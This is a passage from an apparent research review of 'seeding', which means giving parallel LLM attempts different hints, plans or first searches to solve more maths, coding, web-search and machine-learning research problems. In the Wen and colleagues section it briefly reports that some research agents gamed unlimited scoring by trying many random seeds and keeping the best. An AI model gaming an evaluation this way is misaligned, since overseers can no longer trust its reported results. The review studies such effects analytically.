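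- **Variation.** On every problem that at least one seed can solve, the yields differ between seeds. Their average distance from the mean yield is at least some fixed positive amount μ.
- **Fidelity.** No seed is much worse than the unseeded prompt. If N attempts all use the same seed, they leave at most 1 + ε times as many problems unsolved as N unseeded attempts would, where ε is less than 1. This must hold for every seed and every N.

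Let F(N) be the expected share of problems still unsolved after N attempts, and F(∞) the share that would remain unsolved however many attempts followed. The theorem is that

$$F_{\text{seeded}}(N) \le F_{\text{seeded}}(\infty) + \frac{F_{\text{unseeded}}(N) - F_{\text{unseeded}}(\infty)}{1 + C_N}$$

where C_N grows at least in proportion to μ²N/(1 + ε), and F_seeded(∞) is no larger than F_unseeded(∞). Seeding would then have two benefits. Fewer problems would remain permanently unsolved, and coverage would approach its limit faster. The proof gives no values for the constants in C_N, so it cannot show whether ten attempts are enough to benefit.

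Wang and colleagues first show that spreading attempts over many seeds fails less often than using one randomly chosen seed for all of them. In the hard case, the difference is between 65% and 20%. Variation makes this gap large. They then use the fidelity hypothesis to replace the single random seed with the unseeded prompt, so the comparison a developer cares about, seeded against unseeded, depends on that hypothesis.

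For a single problem, that hypothesis grants nearly the whole conclusion. It requires

$$\left(\frac{1-p_j}{1-p_0}\right)^N \le 1+\varepsilon$$

for every N. If p_j is even slightly below p_0, the left side grows without limit and eventually breaks the bound. Every seed must therefore be at least as good as no seed. Once the seeds also differ from one another, at least one must be strictly better, and the mean yield automatically exceeds L_0.

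Fidelity is less demanding when applied across many problems, because a seed can do worse on some if it does better on others. But it still excludes cases in which seeding works well. For example, a benchmark of hard cases might use the same five seeds for all its problems, with each seed right for a fifth of them. Seeding would raise coverage at ten attempts from 18% to 75%. Yet fidelity would fail, because any one seed used alone would never solve four-fifths of the problems, while unseeded attempts would eventually solve nearly all of them.

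Variation without fidelity guarantees nothing. In the easy case the yields range from 0.11 to 0.92, and seeding still loses.

Wang and colleagues describe fidelity as "a guideline for selecting good auxiliary diversity sources rather than an assumption", and advise testing whether a kind of seed harms the results before using it. Such testing is practical for roles and coding instructions, which a developer can reuse on thousands of problems, but much less so for a hypothesis about one bug. They also suggest that the proof could be adapted to require fidelity from only a majority of seeds, but when the seeds are five suspected causes of a bug, four are normally wrong.

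The promise that seeding leaves fewer problems permanently unsolved holds only if attempts can also draw the unseeded prompt. Otherwise, a problem that only unseeded attempts can solve would stay unsolved no matter how many attempts are run.

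## Does seeding solve more maths and coding problems than sampling alone?

Tests of seeding on maths and coding problems have found effects ranging from a gain of 21 points in coverage to a loss of almost eight. Most of that spread is explained by how hard the problems were for the model, how freely the unseeded attempts sampled, and how well the seeds suited the problem.

### Searching over plans

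The 21-point gain comes from PlanSearch, a method for programming problems. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, had noticed that repeated attempts often changed small details of a program and kept its mistaken idea. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who tested roles and coding instructions.) PlanSearch varies the idea before the model writes any code:

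1. The model writes three to six observations about the problem. If the task is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, these might include "sorting the list would help" and "each number determines its partner".
2. The software forms every combination of at most two observations, including the empty one. Four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 combinations.
3. The model derives new observations from each combination, and the software combines those in the same way.
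4. For each final combination, the model writes a plan in plain language. It then writes another plan on the assumption that the original one is wrong.
5. The model turns each plan into pseudocode and then into Python.

With four observations at each stage, this produces 121 combinations and 242 programs. The experiments usually produced 300 to 400 programs per problem. Nobody checks the observations, because their purpose is to make the attempts differ, so many may be false.

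The table shows coverage on LiveCodeBench problems from May to September 2024, which the team chose to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training.

| Model | One unseeded attempt | 200 unseeded | 200 with an idea each | 200 with PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
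| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

In the "idea each" column, one copy of the model writes an idea for a solution and another copy implements it. For the three models other than o1-mini, this simple method achieves between half and four-fifths of the full gain, so combining observations matters less than giving each attempt its own idea.

PlanSearch often lowered the success rate of a single attempt, including for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that gained most at 200 attempts. Planning therefore cannot have produced that model's gain just by making each attempt more careful, without any benefit from variety.

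In another experiment, Wang, Cassano and colleagues took 75 problems that GPT-4o-mini solved only some of the time, had it write five plans for each, and sampled 25 programs per plan. Success rates moved towards 0% or 100% once the plan was fixed, which shows how much depends on the plan. In theory, seeding should work best in this situation, because one good plan can make up for several useless ones.

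A badly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain a gain this large. The team chose a temperature of 0.9 after trying settings from 0 to 1.2 on unseeded attempts and on attempts with one idea each. However, the table favors PlanSearch because it counts programs and leaves out the compute used for planning. When the team compared methods at equal compute, PlanSearch still performed better, but only when the compute budget was large enough.

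The exception is o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. PlanSearch cut the share of problems left unsolved from 44.4% to 23.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 9.2% to 8.7% for o1-mini. Although o1-mini had less room to improve, that doesn't fully explain the difference, because its unsolved share fell by only about 5% of its starting value, while Sonnet's fell by nearly half. Reasoning models may already try several plans within one attempt, or the remaining problems may have been too hard for o1-mini whatever the plan. Results from one reasoning model on one benchmark are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

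### When the baseline samples freely

Smaller gains are easier to attribute to other causes. In Wang and colleagues' test on short Python exercises, coding instructions added 7.8 points, but the temperature of 0.6 may have lowered the unseeded attempts' scores.

They also tried five temperatures from 0 to 1.4 on another benchmark, HumanEval, which has 164 short programming problems. With each method at its best temperature, coding instructions beat unseeded attempts by 2.6%, or about four problems, and ideas written by a second model did so by 1.3%, or about two. Seeding still helped, but only slightly. HumanEval leaves little room for improvement, since unseeded attempts at a temperature of 0.6 already solved 149 of the problems.

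The benefit disappeared in another case, GuidedSampling. This method, from Handa and colleagues, has a model suggest concepts one at a time, such as a theorem or a technique, and then answer the problem with a concept as a hint. The original comparison ran unseeded attempts at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.5. Top-p limits each choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches the chosen value. At 0.5, any token with a probability above 50% is certain to be chosen. In the earlier debugging example, "election" is above that threshold at temperatures of both 1 and 2, so all ten agents would name the election code.

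Labiad and colleagues repeated the comparison on MATH-500, using a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for both seeded and unseeded attempts. They tested all 25 pairings of a concept-writing model and an answering model, drawn from five Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They ran 100 attempts per problem in each condition and used these to estimate coverage at 50 attempts. GuidedSampling had lower coverage than unseeded sampling in 24 pairings, by up to 2.2 points, and 0.1 points higher coverage in the other.

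This was a weak test of seeding. The Qwen models suggested only 1.0 to 1.7 concepts per problem on average, so most problems had just one seed. But Llama 3.2 3B suggested 3.2 per problem, and its coverage also fell, from 88.1% without concepts to 86.7% with them. A bigger limitation is that unseeded attempts already solved 89% to 96% of the problems in the Qwen tests, which left little room for concepts to improve coverage.

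### Problems that repeated sampling keeps failing

To leave more room for improvement, Labiad and colleagues kept only the MATH test problems that an answering model had failed in all 100 attempts. That left 493 problems for the smallest model and 178 for the largest. New unseeded attempts still solved 11% to 18% of them within 50 tries, as one would expect if the models can solve some of the problems, but only rarely. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing it 100 times in a row, and then about a 40% chance of solving it within 50 more attempts.

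On these problems, GuidedSampling raised coverage in 21 of the 25 pairings, by up to 6.8 points. The method and sampling settings were the same as in the failed reproduction, so a change in problem difficulty alone can turn a small loss into a gain.

The team then told the concept writer to list up to ten concepts in one reply, each specific to the problem and different from the rest. This helped in 22 pairings. The largest gain was 9.7 points, from 11.0% to 20.7%, when the 7-billion-parameter model used concepts from the 32-billion-parameter one. Concepts from the smallest model slightly lowered coverage for the two smallest answering models. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote its own concepts, it gained only 0.9 points on the problems it had failed.

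Choosing problems this way favours seeding, because it selects problems where the unseeded prompt works badly. The results are a good guide for someone who has already made 100 failed attempts and must decide what to try next. They do not show that seeding every attempt from the start would have been better, because the selection leaves out the problems that unseeded attempts solved.

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, also studied what to do after a run of failures. They grouped Qwen2.5's solutions by the model's internal activity and found five strategies that a short instruction could reliably bring about:

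- breaking the problem into steps
- setting up equations
- applying a known formula
- working backwards from the answer
- considering what would happen if one condition were different

Unseeded attempts at the same problem mostly followed a single strategy. When the initial attempts all failed, extra attempts using the best alternative strategy solved many more problems than the same number of extra attempts that were unseeded or used the usual strategy.

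The researchers identified the best alternative strategy by looking at which one worked, so the result is an upper limit on what switching can achieve. If each of the four alternatives had an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, picking the winner afterwards would give a success rate of 34%, even though no alternative is better than the others. A user without the answers would have to guess or spread attempts over all four.

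It is also hard to tell a bad strategy from a careless mistake. In one example, the problem is to find the probability that two numbers, each picked at random by a different person from the first six primes, have an even sum. The failed attempt includes the fact that two odd numbers have an even sum, but counts only the case in which both people pick 2. The correct answer is 13/18. Cui and colleagues present the correction as a switch from applying a formula to working in steps, but another unseeded attempt might also have avoided the mistake.

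### Training a model to write the concepts

The largest gain on maths comes from concepts written by a model trained for the purpose. Labiad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write concepts for Qwen2.5-32B, which they left unchanged. For each training problem, the small model wrote eight lists of up to ten concepts. The large model then made 128 attempts at the problem with each list, split evenly among the list's concepts. The more successful of two versions used reinforcement learning, rewarding the small model for each list according to the success rate of the list's best concept.

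The test set was 1,000 new problems from a collection called DeepMath, all of which the 32-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times out of 128:

| Hints given to the 32-billion-parameter model | 1 attempt | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| Ten generic hints | 0.3% | 14.5% | 22.6% |
| Concepts from the untrained 7-billion model | 0.8% | 20.6% | 28.9% |
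| Concepts from the untrained 32-billion model | 0.8% | 23.8% | 33.8% |
| Concepts from the trained 7-billion model | 2.2% | 29.6% | 39.2% |

Luck in sampling does not explain the result, because ten new sets of 128 unseeded attempts solved only 19.4% of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The trained concepts also raised coverage on Omni-MATH 2, a separate set of olympiad-level problems, from 11.3% to 18.6%. They also helped Llama 3.3 70B, a model from another family that was not used in the training. Its coverage rose from 26.2% to 34.3% on DeepMath, but only from 12.5% to 14.0% on Omni-MATH 2.

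Training might have taught the small model to solve a problem and put the answer in a concept. To check, the team had Qwen2.5-32B compare each concept with the known answer. It flagged 0.44% of the concepts, spread over 3% of the problems. Even if the large model solved all of those problems only because of leaked answers, about 17 of the 20 points would remain.

However, the check catches only stated answers. One problem is to count the ways to share 25 balls among five jugglers, with at most seven balls each. Before training, the small model's concept is to use the multinomial theorem. After training, its concept gives the polynomial for one juggler, with a note that raising it to the fifth power covers all five, leaving little but the calculation. Some of the gain may therefore come from the small model solving part of the problem.

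Another weakness is that Qwen2.5-32B also judged whether each final answer matched the known one. Coverage counts a problem as solved if the judge accepts any of 128 answers. If the judge accepted one wrong answer in a thousand, it would mark 12% of problems as solved even when all 128 answers were wrong. The same judge graded every method, so its errors would not necessarily favour concepts. But training rewarded whatever the judge accepted, which could have included wrong answers.

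The team also trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to answer the problems itself. It solved 16.3% of them on the first attempt, compared with 2.2% for the large model with trained concepts. With 128 attempts, the large model with concepts did better, solving 39.2% to the small model's 24.7%.

Writing one list of concepts with the 7-billion-parameter model takes about a quarter as much computation as one answer from the 32-billion-parameter model. That is less than 0.3% of the computation for 128 attempts, or about 2.4% for ten. Training takes far more, because the eight lists for each problem require 1,024 answers and 1,024 verdicts from the judge, so it is worthwhile only if the trained model will write concepts for many problems.

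Seeds that take fewer tokens can also be worth using. When Wang and colleagues counted output tokens on HumanEval, coding instructions added almost none. Ideas from a second model added more, but attempts seeded with them still solved more problems than unseeded attempts with the same total number of tokens.

### Does the seed have to suit the problem?

Any change to a prompt could help on problems that the model had failed with the original prompt. Labiad and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling the trained concepts so that each problem received a list written for a different problem. Coverage was 23.9%, close to the 22.6% for generic hints such as "Work backwards from the desired result". About 15 of the 20 points therefore depended on matching the concepts to the problem. On Omni-MATH 2, generic hints made no difference.

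Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern by adding five kinds of text to maths and coding prompts:

- baking tips
- general advice on studying or solving problems
- ideas for solving the problem
- a rewording of the question
- an exact copy of the question

The text in this list becomes more similar to the question from top to bottom. GPT-4o-mini's coverage at 40 attempts rose and then fell along the list, peaking with ideas for solving the problem. Baking tips and exact copies of the question did not help and sometimes did harm. The researchers think irrelevant text makes individual attempts worse, while a copy does not prompt the model to do anything different.

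Similarity is only a rough measure of usefulness, though. A wrong idea about a geometry problem can resemble the question as closely as the right one. The five kinds of text also differ in how much help they offer, and only one proposes a way to solve the problem. The shuffling test is better controlled because it uses the same concepts in both conditions and changes only which problem each one is paired with.

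Fixed lists of strategies are more relevant than unrelated text but less specific than ideas written for the problem, and the evidence on them is mixed. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) used the same five instructions for every problem to get more varied attempts to train on. One instruction was to look for symmetry, and another was to split the problem into independent parts. Before any training, they tested the effect of the instructions on two small Qwen3 models with 120 questions from recent maths contests.

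At 256 attempts, the instructions raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's coverage from 51.2% to 54.4%, a gain of about four questions, but lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage from 63.3% to 55.8%, a loss of about nine. The success rate of a single attempt barely changed, from 8.0% to 7.7% in the smaller model and from 14.4% to 14.1% in the larger. The changes in coverage therefore come from questions that the models rarely solve.

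Dilkes and colleagues attribute the larger model's result to a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Without instructions, 21.6% of its answers ran past the limit, so they argue that the model was limited more by space than by ideas. This could explain why the instructions added little, but not why they led to a loss of nine questions, because answers with instructions ran past the limit slightly less often (19.6%).

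Dilution is a more natural explanation. If the model solves a question only once or twice in 256 attempts, sending most of those attempts in five unsuitable directions can easily leave it unsolved. Chance may also have played a part, since the whole effect comes from nine questions. Still, the pattern was the same after reinforcement learning, when the instructions raised the smaller model's coverage from 47.5% to 50.8% and lowered the larger one's from 64.2% to 61.7%.

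The test the team used to choose the instructions could not have revealed the problem, because good and bad sets of instructions would score about the same on it. The team started with ten strategies and, using the 4-billion-parameter model itself, selected the five that together solved the most of 250 easier problems. The chosen five solved 235, but every other set of five solved at least 227.

Cui and colleagues compared a generic list of strategies with strategies drawn from the model's own solutions, using both only during training. They tested the trained models without seeds on problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved 17% of these problems, the one trained with five generic approaches, such as planning and analogy, solved 19%, and the one trained with strategies from its own solutions solved 26%. All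 three used the same number of training attempts per problem. The third model's training also directed attempts towards the strategies most likely to teach it something, so the choice of strategies may not explain all of the gain.

### Variety and quality

Spreading attempts over several seeds solves more problems than giving them all the same one. When Labiad and colleagues gave all 128 attempts one randomly chosen trained concept, a single attempt was roughly ten times as likely to succeed as an unseeded one, but coverage at 128 attempts rose only from 19.0% to 22.7%. The concept helped a great deal on a few problems and hardly at all on the rest. Dividing the 128 attempts among two concepts raised coverage to 28.1%, and it reached 32.7% with four concepts and 39.8% with ten, while the success rate of a single attempt stayed between 2.2% and 2.4%.

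The quality of the concepts matters as well as the variety they produce. Concepts from the untrained 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models led to equally varied reasoning, as measured by embeddings, but coverage was about five points higher with the larger model's concepts. The comparison is not exact, because embedding measures can count new phrasing as a new approach.

It is less clear how long these gains will last as models improve. On HumanEval, Wang and colleagues seeded three sizes of Qwen2.5 with ideas each model had generated itself. The number of unsolved problems fell from 15 to 7 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 9 to 7 for the 32-billion model, but stayed at 6 for the 72-billion model. Claude 4 Sonnet, a much stronger model, improved by up to 7.4% on APPS, a harder set of coding problems, so strong models can apparently still benefit when the problems are difficult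 enough. However, Claude 4 Sonnet is far behind the best models of late 2026, and o1-mini, the only model in these tests that reasoned at length before answering, gained almost nothing.

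## Does seeding help agents that search and experiment over many steps?

Giving each attempt a different first search has clearly helped small models answer questions from the web, with almost no extra computation. The evidence is weaker for agents that run experiments. Agents told to propose similar ideas won fewer medals in machine-learning contests, and a team of research agents given nine different directions beat a team given none. However, a later test with 21 teams found no benefit from different starting ideas.

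### Why the first steps matter more

An agent chooses each step based on what it found in earlier ones, whereas a model writing a proof works from the same problem statement throughout. The agent's first search determines which pages it reads, and it uses those pages to choose its next search. Suppose 95% of attempts at a question open with the same search, and that search returns nothing that helps answer it. With four attempts, the chance that at least one opens with a different search is 18.5%, and with ten it is 40%. Sampling still varies the later steps, but most attempts choose those steps after reading the same unhelpful pages.

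Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one passage. The ten runs followed an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in between. Taking the most common answer from three runs raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 points, whereas voting had added 5 to 17 points in earlier work on models that answer in a single turn. Mehta attributes the small gain to early wrong actions that commit the agent to a wrong path, so repeated runs agree on a wrong answer. However, a vote among only three runs is a weak test of this explanation.

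*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that 60% of the first differences between repeated runs appear within the first two steps. This doesn't show that the opening steps are special, because about 60% would also fall there if runs had the same 37% chance of diverging at every step.

Early commitment also affects longer projects. In pilot runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents often settled on an approach too quickly. The researchers then set a minimum time for early exploration, but still list hasty commitment among their findings. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes separate runs of research agents that level off at very different scores, even with considerable extra compute. These runs probably did not all make the same choices, so repeating a run already provides some variety.

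### A different first search for each attempt

Murali and colleagues use the term "anchor collapse" for attempts that open with similar searches, read mostly the same pages and then fail together. As with the ZooKeeper bug, the cause is that agents favour an opening that rarely works.

To measure how similar two searches are, the researchers used the Jaccard distance between their sets of words, A and B:

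$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The distance is 0 when both searches use the same words and 1 when they share none. For example, "total number of articles published by Nature in 2020" and the same search without "total" share eight of nine words, so the distance is 1/9, or about 0.11.

The team ran Qwen3-8B four times without seeding on each question in GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants. When all four attempts failed, their first searches were mostly similar and they retrieved many of the same documents. The questions with at least one success also included a group with more varied searches and less overlap in the documents retrieved.

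This link does not show that similar searches cause failure, and Mehta found the opposite pattern. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% where they followed four or more.

The difficulty of the questions probably explains the conflict. Mehta's models were right 72% to 82% of the time overall, so their most common path was usually a good one. Qwen3-8B solved only 26% of the GAIA questions in four attempts. When a model mostly fails, attempts that agree often share the same mistake.

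Changing the first searches and measuring coverage is a better test. Murali and colleagues did this with DivInit, the method from the NASA example, in which four attempts start from four of 16 candidate queries. The software first selects the two queries that are furthest apart. It then adds the query whose nearest neighbour among those already selected is furthest away, and repeats this until it has four. If S is the set of queries selected so far, the next one is

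$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \notin S}\ \min_{s \in S} d(c,s)$$

Seeding with DivInit adds almost no compute. Four unseeded attempts of eight turns each make 32 calls to the model, while DivInit makes 29, because one longer call replaces the four that would have written the opening searches.

The table shows coverage with four attempts, averaged over five sets of multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several documents. The agents searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

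| Model | Unseeded | Different first searches | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.0% | 27.8% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.5% | 36.6% | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.6% | 46.0% | 7.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | 28.0% | 34.0% | 6.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.0% | 50.2% | 5.2 |

These averages had a standard deviation of about one point over three repeats, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gains. Murali and colleagues also tested three of the models on three benchmarks that use the live web. Coverage rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 7.2 points.

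A badly chosen temperature does not seem to explain the gains either. With Qwen3-8B, the researchers ran unseeded attempts at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Coverage tended to rise with temperature but levelled off below what DivInit achieved at a temperature of 1.0. However, the higher temperatures applied to whole attempts and may have made their later steps less reliable. Raising the temperature only for the first search would be a closer comparison.

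### Variety or better searches?

DivInit could help simply because each of its searches is better. The prompt asks for queries that target different parts of the question, which may stop the model from putting the whole question into one search. This seems to have helped with the question about a NASA award. The unseeded attempts searched for the journalist, the date, the website, the scientist and the award all at once. With DivInit, three of the four attempts found the right number. If variety alone explained the improvement, we would expect one lucky opening more often than three good ones.

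Across many questions, though, the new prompt alone barely raised coverage. When Qwen3-8B wrote four queries and used them all, coverage was 26.5% on GAIA and 50.6% on HotpotQA, compared with 26.0% and 50.4% for unseeded attempts in the main results. Picking four queries at random from the pool of 16 gave 27.2% coverage on GAIA. Most of the benefit appeared only when the model wrote more queries than it needed and the software kept the ones that differed most from each other.

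The size of that benefit is uncertain because the full method's reported coverage on GAIA with Qwen3-8B is 30.2% in the main results, 30.6% in the test of pool sizes and 34.0% in the comparison with random selection. GAIA has only 103 questions here, so the advantage over random selection is between three and seven questions. The HotpotQA results are more reliable because they use 500 questions. Coverage there was 50.6% with a pool of four, and between 54.0% and 55.8% with pools of 8, 16 and 32.

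Individual cases are harder to interpret. One GAIA question is how many of the articles *Nature* published in 2020 would be wrong if all of them relied on statistical significance, with an average p-value of 0.04. The expected answer is 41, which is 4% of 1,002 articles (40.08), rounded up. All four unseeded attempts began by looking for the number of articles. One seeded attempt began with examples of mistaken claims of significance, then looked up the number of articles and combined the two facts. The seed may have led it to the step the others missed. But two unseeded attempts also found the figure of 1,002 and then used it wrongly, so another unseeded attempt might have succeeded.

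In another case, the seeds seem to have hurt. The question asks for the name of a location in a *Doctor Who* episode, exactly as it appears in the script's first scene heading. One unseeded attempt gave the correct answer, "THE CASTLE", while all four seeded attempts failed. Three of the seeded attempts found the script, but two gave the episode's title instead and the other wrote "The Castle" rather than all capitals. These three mistakes came after the search, so the case provides little evidence about whether different searches help.

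### Do the attempts stay different?

Diversifying only the first search appears to be enough. When Murali and colleagues had Qwen3-8B choose diverse queries at later turns too, they found no overall gain on the live-web benchmarks. On HLE, a set of very hard expert questions, coverage was 13.9% when they diversified only the first turn and 11.1% to 13.5% when they also diversified later turns.

Their explanation is that when attempts read different pages at the start, they keep searching differently without further help. As evidence, they report that questions with more varied first searches also had more varied searches over the whole run, with a correlation of 0.42 for unseeded attempts and 0.35 for DivInit. But the whole run includes the first search, so some of this correlation is automatic. The result may also depend on attempts working alone. In *ExComm* (2026), parallel agents share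 information, and the system revises their plans after every step to keep them different.

It is unclear how far the gains extend to stronger models. Murali and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with model size, as it did for Qwen3. But the benefit was slightly smaller for the larger Gemma model than for the smaller one, and the largest model in the study has only 12 billion parameters. Stronger models can be repetitive. In Mehta's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of the four models and the least varied. But on questions that such a model usually gets right, moving it away from its most common opening could lower coverage.

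### Different first ideas in machine-learning contests

A poor search uses up one turn, but an agent can lose hours to a poor experiment. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) studied agents on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past contests from the website Kaggle, where people compete to build the best machine-learning model. An agent wins a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entries.

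Each agent starts by drafting up to five solutions. It then repeatedly picks an existing solution to debug or improve, which produces a branching tree of programs. The researchers measured the variety of the first drafts by the Shannon entropy of the types of model that the agent planned to train:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of drafts that use type i. Five drafts of the same type have an entropy of 0 bits, and five of different types have log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. If three drafts share one type and the other two each use a different type of their own, the entropy is about 1.37 bits.

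Over 11,000 runs with six language models, agents with more varied drafts tended to win more medals. The three models that won the most averaged 3.5 types in their first five drafts, compared with 2.8 for the other three. This correlation could arise even if variety didn't help, because a more capable model may both know more methods and write better code.

To test whether variety itself matters, the team ran DeepSeek R1 on 22 of the contests, ten times each, in two agent programs. One program always builds on its best solution so far. The other also spends time on less explored branches. Both normally encourage variety in three ways:

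- They show the model descriptions of its earlier drafts.
- They ask it to vary its solutions.
- They request one minimal solution, then two moderate ones and two advanced ones.

For the low-variety version, the researchers dropped the requests for varied solutions and different levels of complexity, and told the model to propose ideas similar to its earlier drafts. The share of contests in which an agent's first drafts used at most two types rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell by 6.9 points in the program that always builds on its best solution and by 8.4 points in the other.

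Audran-Reiss and colleagues estimate that two contests account for about half of the loss. Both involve text normalization, turning written expressions such as dates into the words a person would say. The low-variety agents repeatedly tried to use T5, a language model from 2020, and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried methods that worked. If these two contests caused exactly half of the loss, the medal rate fell by roughly 40 points on each and by an average of about 4 points on the other 20.

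Variety therefore helped largely by keeping agents from depending on a method they could not get to work. This resembles the hard case in the earlier calculations. The benefit could shrink as agents become better programmers, but Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect the choice of ideas to matter more then, because agents will be limited by what they try rather than by what they can build. Their experiment can't test this because it used a model from early 2025.

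The low-variety agents were not encouraged to be different, but they also were not told to start with a minimal solution, which may explain part of the result. On the text contests, a simple first draft, such as a table of common replacements, would probably have produced a valid entry. The normal agents submitted a valid entry 98% of the time, compared with 92% and 90% for the two low-variety versions. A fairer test would ask both groups to start simply and vary only how similar their ideas are.

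Changing the temperature did not make up for removing these instructions. The team removed all three sources of variety from the program that always builds on its best solution, then ran it at temperatures above and below DeepSeek's recommended 0.6. The medal rate did not change noticeably. Higher temperatures did improve the agents' Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons of their scores, so they may have brought gains too small to win more medals.

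The experiment differs from seeding in two ways. It took variety away from agents that already had it and asked them for similarity, so the loss probably overstates what seeds would add to a neutral prompt. The five drafts also belong to a single attempt, in which the agent can see its earlier drafts when it writes a new one. Agents in separate attempts have no such record to help them avoid repetition, so seeds could be more useful to them.

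### Different directions for a team of researchers

The experiment by Wen and colleagues is closer to seeding in practice, since it compared nine agents that had different vague directions with nine that had none. Their task was to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, and their score was the share of the performance gap that a training method recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{weak}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}} - S_{\text{weak}}}$$

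S_weak is the weak model's accuracy, and S_ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If these were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 75% would recover 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23. The team with directions reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 agent-hours. The team without directions improved more slowly. Anthropic says it reached almost triple the human result, which would be a little below 0.69.

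Wen and colleagues used entropy here too, but across agents instead of drafts. At each point in the run, they calculated the team's entropy over the eleven families of method. Nine agents in nine different families would have an entropy of 3.17 bits, while six agents in one family and three in another would have 0.92. Agents given directions stayed more spread out than agents without them, which soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself.

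Each condition had only one team, which weakens the comparison. The researchers calculated 90% confidence intervals for entropy by resampling individual agents, but the agents read each other's findings on a shared forum, so one lucky discovery could lift a whole team. The intervals therefore don't measure how differently another team might have done. The agents could also submit unlimited solutions for scoring, and some exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the best.

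### The follow-up with more teams

An August 2026 follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, repeated the comparison with more teams on a different problem. Claude Opus 4.8 agents trained small models to behave better, for example by lying less or resisting attempts to get around their safety training. A method's score combines several safety benchmarks and measures how much it closes the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, as a share of that gap. Methods that clearly damage the model's other abilities do not count.

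By default, the five agents in a team received the same briefing and chose their own directions. To test seeding, the researchers collected seven proposals from experienced researchers for making the model Phi-4-mini resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. They then ran seven teams of each of three kinds:

- teams with no human proposal
- teams in which all five agents received the same proposal
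- teams in which each agent received a different proposal

Neither use of the proposals helped. The three groups' average scores stayed within one another's confidence intervals throughout, and the teams without proposals finished with the highest average.

The seeds created variety at first. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and measured entropy over eleven consecutive methods at a time. Teams with five proposals started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one. Runs lasted roughly 150 methods, and the difference disappeared within about the first 20. In the second half, all three groups were at about 0.4 bits, close to the 0.44 bits for ten methods from one family and one from another.

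A broader comparison also found no benefit from human ideas. Across seven kinds of bad behaviour, 30 teams given one human proposal each reached similar scores to 30 teams given none. This comparison tested the value of a human starting point, so it doesn't show whether variety within a team helps.

### Why might the two experiments disagree?

Chance could explain much of the disagreement. The April test had only one team per condition, so its result could mean only that the team with directions happened to do well or the team without them happened to do badly. The August test is less vulnerable to chance, but it covers only one kind of bad behaviour in one small model.

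The seeds also differed. In April the agents received a vague direction, while in August they received a full proposal and had to implement it faithfully before changing its main idea. The proposals also seem to have needed a lot of improvement. The best of the seven closed about 10% of the gap on its own, while the best method that agents found in the main run, without human proposals, closed 67%. This comparison is unfair to the human researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

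Agents without proposals also had another source of ideas in August. Before each run, four other agents surveyed published methods and wrote instructions for reproducing them, and every team could read the survey. In a separate test on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes, removing the survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, with one run in each condition. Proposals may change little if the survey already gives agents plenty of starting points.

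Finally, converging on one family of methods may do no harm if that family is the best one. Across ten kinds of bad behaviour, teams that explored more widely did not score higher. Teams made about 80% of their progress in the first quarter of a run, and Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the exploratory phase is the productive one. But the first improvements to an untrained model are usually the easiest, so a team that explored nothing might show the same pattern.

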